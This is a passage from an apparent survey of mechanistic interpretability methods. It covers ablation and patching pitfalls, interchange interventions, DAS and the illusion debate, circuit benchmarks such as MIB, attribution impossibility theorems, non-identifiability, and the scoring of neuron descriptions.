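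Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin changed by at most 1%. The activations were nearly the same for every question. Their typical deviation was 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the rest of the network relied on. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons held anything specific to Paris or any other answer.

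Gupta and colleagues met the same problem in their networks with known circuits, where zeroing made components outside the circuit seem important. Zeroing can show that a model needs certain neurons to be active. To show that the neurons carry particular information, researchers need a test that changes the information while leaving the neurons active. The random control in Goodfire's demonstration can't establish that neurons carry particular information, because the neurons in Yavuz's first study passed that control too.

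### Backups and interchangeable parts

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. When researchers ablate the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small, backup heads that had been inactive start copying the name. McGrath and colleagues named this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured how badly compensation by other components can distort a ranking. When they patched each group alone, the main name movers had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. They then repeated the test while holding other, later components at their original values to prevent them from compensating. This time the main name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

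Holding later components fixed does not always help. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues added this step to a method for finding circuits, the resulting circuits were worse on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and the step helped only partly on Qwen3-1.7B. Patching several components at once worked more reliably. A search that started with large sets of heads and narrowed them down found better circuits on all three models than scoring heads one at a time. Such a search can place a main head and its backup in the same set, which makes their joint effect visible.

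Redundancy also weakens the claim that one particular group of neurons is responsible for an answer. Yavuz's second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and patched in their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In most cases the model then favored the intermediate answer, Simba, over the final one, Scar. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all.

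| Model | Questions | Flipped by the 12 neurons | Flipped by 12 random neurons | Flipped by either of two non-overlapping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough in Qwen, 7 in Gemma and 8 in Llama. Separate subsets each flipped the answer on 13 of the 15 questions where the model had been unsure (a margin below 4), but on only 4 of the 13 where it had been confident. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming.

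Unlike the neurons in the first study, these responded to content. Values from an unrelated question disrupted the answer, and the groups had much weaker effects on other questions. But saying that "these 12 neurons" produce the answer claims too much if four of them, or a different four, would be enough. The results probably understate the number of alternatives, because Yavuz searched only within the 12 neurons already selected. Méloux and colleagues had earlier enumerated explanations in toy networks and found many competing ones.

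### Testing what a component represents

Ablation and patching can show that a component matters, but the proposed circuit for the Mary and John sentence also includes claims about what each part does. Interchange interventions test these claims. The researcher writes down a small causal model of the task, uses it to predict what each patch should do, and then runs activation patching to check the predictions.

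Suppose the causal model has a variable for the position of the repeated name. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the repeated name comes second. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to", it comes first. The right answer is "Mary" both times. If the four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry the position, then copying their activations from the second sentence into the first should make the later heads skip the first name. That name is Mary in the first sentence, so the model should wrongly answer "John".

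This prediction is much more specific than "the answer will get worse". Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of sentences and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a score of 100% means the causal model faithfully describes the network under the interventions tried. Scores that high are uncommon.

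Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead tests a prediction that the model's behavior will not change. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it, the researcher replaces activations with those from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and checks that the model still behaves as before. If the four heads carry only the position of the repeated name, the model should still answer "Mary" when their activations are replaced with those from "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", because the repeated name is again second. If the hypothesis treats a component as irrelevant, replacing its activation with one from any input should also leave the model's behavior unchanged.

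In this case the hypothesis would probably fail, at least in part. Mueller and colleagues report that the four heads also carry information about which name is repeated, so swapping in Tom would corrupt that information. A vague hypothesis is harder to refute. If it treats few pairs of inputs as equivalent, it permits few swaps, and the model's behaviour stays the same whether or not the hypothesis is right. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence for a hypothesis that permits many swaps.

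### Patching a single direction

Concepts often correspond to a direction in activation space, not to a whole head or layer. Researchers can patch along one direction v, of length 1, and leave the rest of the activation alone. If h is the current activation and h′ the one from the other input,

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h)·v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training v until patching along it changes the model's output as the causal model predicts. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can have this effect even along a direction the model doesn't normally use.

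Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x. The input reaches the output only through h₃, because h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always 0. Changing h₂ would change the output, though. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the network outputs for the input 5, even though h₃ hasn't changed. The patch does this by using the difference between the two inputs' h₁ values to change h₂.

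Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to find two directions for the position of the repeated name. One was in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute much. The other was in the residual stream after that layer, where the signal should pass. As a check, they removed the part of the MLP direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, and the part of the residual stream direction that has no effect on later components.

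| What they patched | Reduction in m | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP of layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The direction in the residual stream passed the check easily, but the one in the MLP lost most of its effect. Patching the entire MLP had, if anything, slightly strengthened the right answer.

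Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" and say the effects are simply facts about how networks represent things. They also argue that good directions can fail the check. When they applied it to h₃ in the small network, patching from 5 into 1 moved the output only to 1.8, even though h₃ plainly carries the signal. But they had left the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1, which the patching formula assumes. Scaled to length 1, it moves the output to 5. The suspicious direction also passes when scaled, so the check can't distinguish the two in a network this small. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the hidden activations swaps the directions' roles.

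The disagreement is therefore about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and report about 85% interchange accuracy in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that shifts m by nearly half is significant even if it rarely flips an answer alone.

The evidence favours Makelov and colleagues on the narrower question of what GPT-2 normally does. If patching a direction alone has an effect but patching the whole layer, including that direction, does not, the model probably doesn't normally use that direction. Wu and colleagues are right that the direction reveals a real way to steer the model. Researchers who want to claim more should report the same two comparisons, one patching the whole component and one patching the direction with the ignored part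 removed.

### Scoring a whole circuit

A circuit consists of many components and connections, so researchers test it by patching everything outside it. If m(C) is the result with only the circuit C left intact, m(N) the result for the full network and m(∅) the result with everything patched, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose the full network scores 3.5, the fully patched one −0.5 and the circuit 2.5. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3/4, meaning it recovers three quarters of the model's preference for the right name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

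Faithfulness depends on the circuit's size, and most methods rank all the connections without fixing a size. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure it at many sizes and summarise the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. For example, suppose a method's circuits have these scores:

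| Share of connections kept | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of its two ends:

CPR = 0.5·(0 + 1.2)/2 + 0.5·(1.2 + 1)/2 = 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85

CMD = 0.5·(1 + 0.2)/2 + 0.5·(0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35

The circuit at 50% outperforms the full model. This can happen because some components favor the wrong name, and leaving them out strengthens the model's preference for the right one. If the circuit had matched the model exactly, with a faithfulness of 1, CPR would have been 0.75 and CMD 0.25, so outperforming the model improves CPR and worsens CMD. CPR suits a researcher looking for the components that help with a task, while CMD suits one who wants to describe everything the model does, including what works against the right answer.

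### Results from the MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark, MIB, from four tasks: the Mary and John sentences, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. They used four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and a small network with a known circuit. The table gives CMD for some of the methods they compared, including gradient-based attribution patching and mask optimisation, which trains a mask that determines which connections to keep.

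| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Mask optimisation | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
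| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average, and mask optimisation was competitive where the researchers could run it. The last method in the table makes no interventions and instead looks for components whose outputs resemble the inputs of later ones. It did much worse, which supports testing circuits causally, but the score is based on patching and so favours methods that patch. Methods that used the same counterfactual inputs as the evaluation also did better than those that replaced activations with averages.

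A second part of MIB uses interchange interventions to test methods for locating a single variable. For example, the causal model carries a 1 into the tens column when adding 17 + 25, but carries nothing when adding 30 + 47. If a method has found where the network stores the carry, copying what is stored there from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table gives interchange accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B as a percentage, averaged over layers. RAVEL is the test with facts about cities that SAEBench also uses.

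| What the method patches | Position of the answer, multiple choice | Position of the answer, easier science questions | Carried digit, addition | Country, RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained with DAS | 77 | 74 | 54 | 58 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 69 | 47 | 53 |
| Selected SAE features | 58 | 55 | 38 | 50 |
| The whole activation vector | 46 | 47 | 35 | 47 |

DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions on examples of the variable being tested. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer because the same procedure selected among both. SAE features did no better than neurons. This is a serious result for SAEs, which are meant to provide better units than neurons, but it applies only to variables that researchers had named in advance.

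No method convincingly found the carried digit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not add by carrying, or may store the digit in a form that directions can't capture. A low score is consistent with either explanation, and the same ambiguity affects any interchange test that fails.

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, turned MIB into a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains in locating variables from the one team that entered, which used low-dimensional and non-linear transformations of the activations. Non-linear methods may find variables that DAS can't, but, like large probes, they may also learn to compute the variable themselves.

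Three teams entered eight methods for locating circuits. One method averaged the scores of four existing methods and raised CPR for GPT-2 on the name task from 2.30, with exact patching, to 2.43. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when the researchers resampled the data. Its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.08 for most combinations of task and model, but 0.45 on multiple choice with Llama-3.1, where plain attribution patching had scored 0.09. On the name task, the older methods' CMD was already so close to 0 that there was little room for improvement.

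A method that scores well on both CPR and CMD hasn't necessarily found one circuit that does well on both. For GPT-2 on the name task, attribution patching with integrated gradients has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. These scores must come from different circuits, because for any one set of circuits, CMD can't be smaller than the difference between CPR and 1, which here is 0.85. The circuits presumably differ because the ranking for CPR puts helpful connections first, while the ranking for CMD ignores whether an effect is positive or negative.

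### Circuits that outperform their models

Entries from 2026 have raised CPR much higher. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAttr, a method that trains a ranking of components directly. At each step, MAttr picks a random circuit size, keeps that many top-ranked components, patches the rest, and adjusts the ranking to improve the model's answer. It took first place on the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

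An average of 5.6 means the circuits preferred the right answer far more strongly than the models did. By the rule above, their average CMD must be at least 4.6, which is worse than for a random ranking. MAttr is very good at finding components that promote the right answer, but these circuits do not accurately describe how the models behave.

Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. Very high faithfulness at one circuit size can make up for poor faithfulness at another. The score also depends mostly on large circuits, since half the area lies between 50% and 100% of the connections. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness has to reach 1 when all connections are included. They propose compactness, a measure that counts how often the circuit still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits much more weight.

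Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr with their own method, JuntaLearner, on MIB, this time using whole heads and layers instead of connections. MAttr did better on CPR, mostly because its circuits outperformed the models. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.24 against 0.92 for MAttr. Gradient methods have also improved on CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, a version of attribution patching that changes how gradients pass through the network, had the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two.

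CPR and CMD both measure what a circuit can do when the rest of the model is patched. Neither measures whether the model needs the circuit, or whether the circuit is specific to the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a test for each. "Kill" is how much of its performance the model loses when they patch the circuit itself. "Net" is kill minus the average damage the same patch does to other tasks. They ran these tests on attention heads in three models and five tasks, with extra weight for small circuits. Higher is better in every column.

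| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

MAttr nearly matches the leaders on faithfulness but falls behind on the other two. Its training rewards circuits that work alone, while JuntaLearner's rewards circuits whose removal does damage, so each does best on the kind of test it was built for. Attribution patching with integrated gradients, the strongest baseline on MIB, comes last of the five. The heads it ranked highest in Qwen3-1.7B may be essential to a task without being a mechanism for it. They were often the same heads from task to task, and removing them did so much damage elsewhere that the method's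 net score was negative on three of five tasks.

Exact patching does almost as well as JuntaLearner here, despite its poor results on some MIB tasks. It tests heads one at a time, so it should be vulnerable to self-repair, but self-repair seems to have had little effect on its results on these tasks. JuntaLearner's main advantage is speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact patching took 97 minutes.

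All of these scores concern where a circuit is, so a list of 26 heads could score well on faithfulness even if every description of what those heads do were wrong. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that explaining what a circuit's parts do still depends largely on people, and that benchmarks have mostly neglected this task. The paper introduces a benchmark for such explanations, based on networks whose circuits are known.

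## What can be proved about explanations and their tests

Experiments like those on circuits show how well a method worked on certain models, but not whether it would work better on others. A proof applies to every method and model that meets its assumptions. The most useful proofs in this field concern what an attribution can reveal about a model and how many different explanations can pass the same test.

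### What the Shapley axioms guarantee

To calculate Shapley values for a model, researchers treat its features as the players of a game and its score as the payoff to divide. Let n be the number of features, and let v(S) be the score when the features in a set S keep their values and all others take baseline values, here 0. Feature i then receives

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (v(S with i added) − v(S))

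where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The formula is equivalent to restoring the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. Take the small model s(x) = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2·x₃ at (1, 1, 1). Restoring x₁ adds 1 if x₂ is still missing and nothing otherwise, so its average is 0.5. The same goes for x₂, and x₃ always adds 0.2. The Shapley values are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0.2).

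The case for using this rule rests on four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the score minus the baseline score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that the model never uses gets 0.
- **Symmetry:** two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal attributions.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. The small model shows why, since linearity splits it into max(x₁, x₂) and 0.2·x₃. In the first part, x₃ gets 0 because it plays no role, and x₁ and x₂ must share 1 equally. In the second part, x₃ gets the whole 0.2.

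But the proof takes v as given, and someone has to choose it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that researchers have defined a missing feature in many ways, and that these definitions give very different attributions. If the baseline for the small model is (1, 0, 0) instead of (0, 0, 0), the Shapley values become (0, 0, 0.2).

Another common choice sets v(S) to the model's average output over data points that share the input's values for the features in S. This can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model computes y² and ignores x. Nearly all the data points (x, y) are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and the input to explain is a rare point at (5, 5). Knowing either x or y is enough to identify this point. The method therefore splits the rise in output, from an average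 of about 2.5 to 25, equally between the two features, and x gets 11.25. They found that the method had the same fault on a real linear model of diabetes progression, which ignored seven of its ten features. They warn that an analyst checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature.

Even with an agreed baseline, the axioms don't guarantee that an attribution predicts the effect of changing a feature. In the small model, x₁ has an attribution of 0.5, but lowering x₁ to 0 doesn't change the score and raising it to 2 adds 1. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions for which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of exactly 0 while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) attributes the problem to the game-theoretic formulation itself,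 because people use Shapley values for tasks other than dividing a payoff.

### Questions that attributions cannot answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves how serious this gap can be. Its theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline, as the efficiency axiom requires. A method is linear, in the paper's sense, if each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature.

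The theorem concerns questions about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower a loan applicant's score. Suppose someone has to answer from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of answering "raise" when that is correct, and sensitivity is the probability of answering "lower" when that is correct, each for the least favourable model. Then

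specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, and no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a better combination.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

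A pair of one-feature models is enough to show the idea. Scale income so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant has 1, and let

A(t) = t

B(t) = 1.5·t up to t = 0.8, and 2 − t after that

Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so by completeness the attribution is 1 for both. But a slightly higher income raises the score in A and lowers it in B. If a person who sees an attribution of 1 answers "lower" with probability p, specificity is at most 1 − p and sensitivity is at most p, which gives the inequality. The same pair works with any number of features, because if a model depends only on income, then by linearity income's attribution is the same as in the one-feature case.

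This result covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For simple random models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with suitable baselines, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign for the local slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attributions could show, for changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test was about single pixels, which is harder than what most users would use a heatmap to find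 out.

The theorem doesn't cover some questions. Attributions answer them correctly if the model is linear, and the gradient correctly identifies whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough. Anyone who can run the model can also test the changes directly. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output changes no faster than its input. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where the model responds to the watermark, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Removal tests and infidelity also require running the model, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

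### Complex models and correlated features

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* how much an explanation of one prediction narrows down what the whole model could be. They compare the set of functions that make the same prediction for an input with the subset that also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the subset is less complex than the full set, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

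SHAP is uninformative by this standard about decision trees in general, but informative about shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because the slope at one point doesn't limit the function's values a short distance away. They become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small. A developer could also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds for a whole region around the input. The definition is demanding, because an explanation that correctly answers a person's specific question can still fail it by not making the set of possible models any simpler. But it shows that a single SHAP explanation is weak evidence about a complex model's behaviour on other inputs.

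*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can at once reflect the model, stay the same when developers retrain it, and put every feature in order. If two features carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run may produce an equally good model that relies more on the second. A ranking that reflects the model must then change between runs. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

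Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. This is good advice for studying the data. The instability of feature rankings across models matters less when auditing one deployed model, because the ranking should change if the model does.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for at least one input. It measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the same outputs. The result formalizes Rudin's argument, but it doesn't rule out short explanations that are nearly always right.

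### Many circuits for one behaviour

The evidence for a claim about a network's internals can fit more than one answer, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured the extent of this problem in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

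The researchers first listed the network's possible circuits, ran each one without the rest of the network, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A neuron can have several readings. For example, a neuron's activation might be the sum of the two inputs, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. That neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if the threshold is 1.5. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

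They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that carried the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 different ways to match the algorithms to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

Some of these explanations probably differ only by a connection that has no effect, so the totals overstate the number of distinct explanations. The matches to two different algorithms are harder to dismiss.

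The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to about four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they may allow fewer explanations than these totals suggest. But the problem persists with more realistic data. In a network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Yavuz's interchangeable groups of neurons suggest that the problem also affects pre-trained language models.

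### Matching any algorithm to any network

In an interchange intervention, researchers can pass a layer's activations through a reversible map, swap some of the resulting numbers, and convert back. Distributed alignment search uses only linear maps, which amount to rotating the axes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task.

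The theorem also assumes that each layer's activations still identify the input exactly, and that some setting of them can produce each possible output. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are, and the algorithm's steps must fit into the order of the network's layers. Under these assumptions, a complicated map can achieve a perfect match by acting as a lookup table, converting every swap into activations that happen to produce the algorithm's answer.

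Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia language models matched an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched models with random weights almost perfectly, although those models couldn't do the task. In the model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. Comparing trained models with randomly weighted ones would therefore have revealed the problem with non-linear maps, just as control tasks reveal when probes memorise.

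Testing on new data also showed the limits of these maps. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on some names had low accuracy on others. The theorem guarantees that a matching map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs.

### Ways to narrow the choice

One reply is to restrict the maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the problem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues answer that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of maps, and that researchers should judge the choice by how well the resulting explanations generalise and predict.

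Linear maps are the usual choice, and some evidence supports them. In a network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, researchers could not find the expected algorithm in groups of neurons but found it after a rotation. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pre-trained large language model stores non-linearly. Small recurrent networks do store some variables that way, however, so allowing only linear maps could miss real mechanisms. This restriction also doesn't make the explanation unique, since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches using groups of neurons without any rotation.

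Another approach is to rank the explanations that remain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, borrow criteria from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity, success on data that nobody had when proposing the explanation, and the ability to connect separate observations. They also want explanations to be hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity

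where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. Suppose a researcher claims that certain attention heads carry the position of a repeated name, then adds "except when the name is Tom". If the exception improves the fit by 2 bits but takes 10 bits to state, the score falls by 8, and the original claim is better.

Simplicity is a weaker criterion than success on new data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three ways to measure simplicity, which can rank explanations differently, and Méloux and colleagues report that it could not single out one explanation in their networks. Testing on new data did reveal that the maps in Sutter and colleagues' study were fitted to particular names.

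Some rival explanations may also be the same one in different forms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They estimate this for a pair of networks as follows:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged.
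2. Measure how well a linear transformation converts one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether each variant is closer to the network it came from than to the other network.
4. Give a score near 1 if the variants are equally close to both, and near 0 if they are always closer to their own.

To check the method, they wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks from each. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted. Networks built from the same program scored high with each other. Networks built from different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with networks built from the counting programs. On the task with two names, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between them, in line with earlier findings that the two families use different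 circuits.

This procedure is a promising way to transfer an explanation from a small model to a large one. It doesn't resolve the XOR case because it compares two networks, and the XOR explanations all describe the same one. It also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit.

Researchers can also accept that there is no single right explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities and make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends showing the whole set of explanations that fit the evidence instead of reporting an arbitrary one. Accepting several explanations is enough for a researcher who wants to steer a model, since any explanation that predicts the effect of an intervention will do. But an auditor cannot claim that a model does not use some piece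 of information if another explanation fits the evidence equally well and includes that information.

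## Tests of whether an explanation predicts what the model will do

When several explanations fit the same evidence, researchers can compare how well each one predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that claims to refuse a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Although that would be a poor policy, if the claim is accurate, a reader can predict that the model will refuse to give a recipe for bath bombs and will answer a dangerous question that avoids the word. Researchers can test both predictions by sending the model these requests.

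These tests work for descriptions of neurons as well as for self-explanations, and they don't require knowing the correct explanation. However, an explanation can improve predictions without being faithful, for example by pointing out something about the task that the reader had missed. Good experiments therefore compare readers who see the explanation with readers who see the same material without it.

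### Predicting when a neuron or feature activates

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to describe neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL and to score the descriptions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises the procedure:

1. Find the five text excerpts, each 64 tokens long, that activate the neuron most.
2. Show them to GPT-4 and ask for a short description, such as "years".
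3. Give GPT-4 the description without the activations, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some test excerpts.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guesswork.

Researchers call this simulation scoring. More than 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI, which published the work, acknowledged that most descriptions scored poorly. It also warned that even the good ones describe only a correlation and could fail on different kinds of text.

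Simulation is expensive because the scoring model has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced cheaper tests for sparse autoencoder features. In detection, a language model reads a description and decides which of several passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are highlighted, and the model decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

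Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. A description that names the right word but not the context it has to appear in can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 descriptions. The rank correlation between these ratings and the test scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### How wrong or vague descriptions get high scores

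Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, explain how a false description can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses five excerpts containing the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. The first five all include "2000", so the description predicts them correctly. If 1% of the excerpts in the corpus mention 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The test will miss the error about 95% of the time, even though the description is wrong about one of the two years it names.

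They built a test that looks for such errors directly. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit a description, and the researchers searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. They then measured

precision = share of the text fitting the description that activates the neuron

recall = share of the text activating the neuron that fits the description

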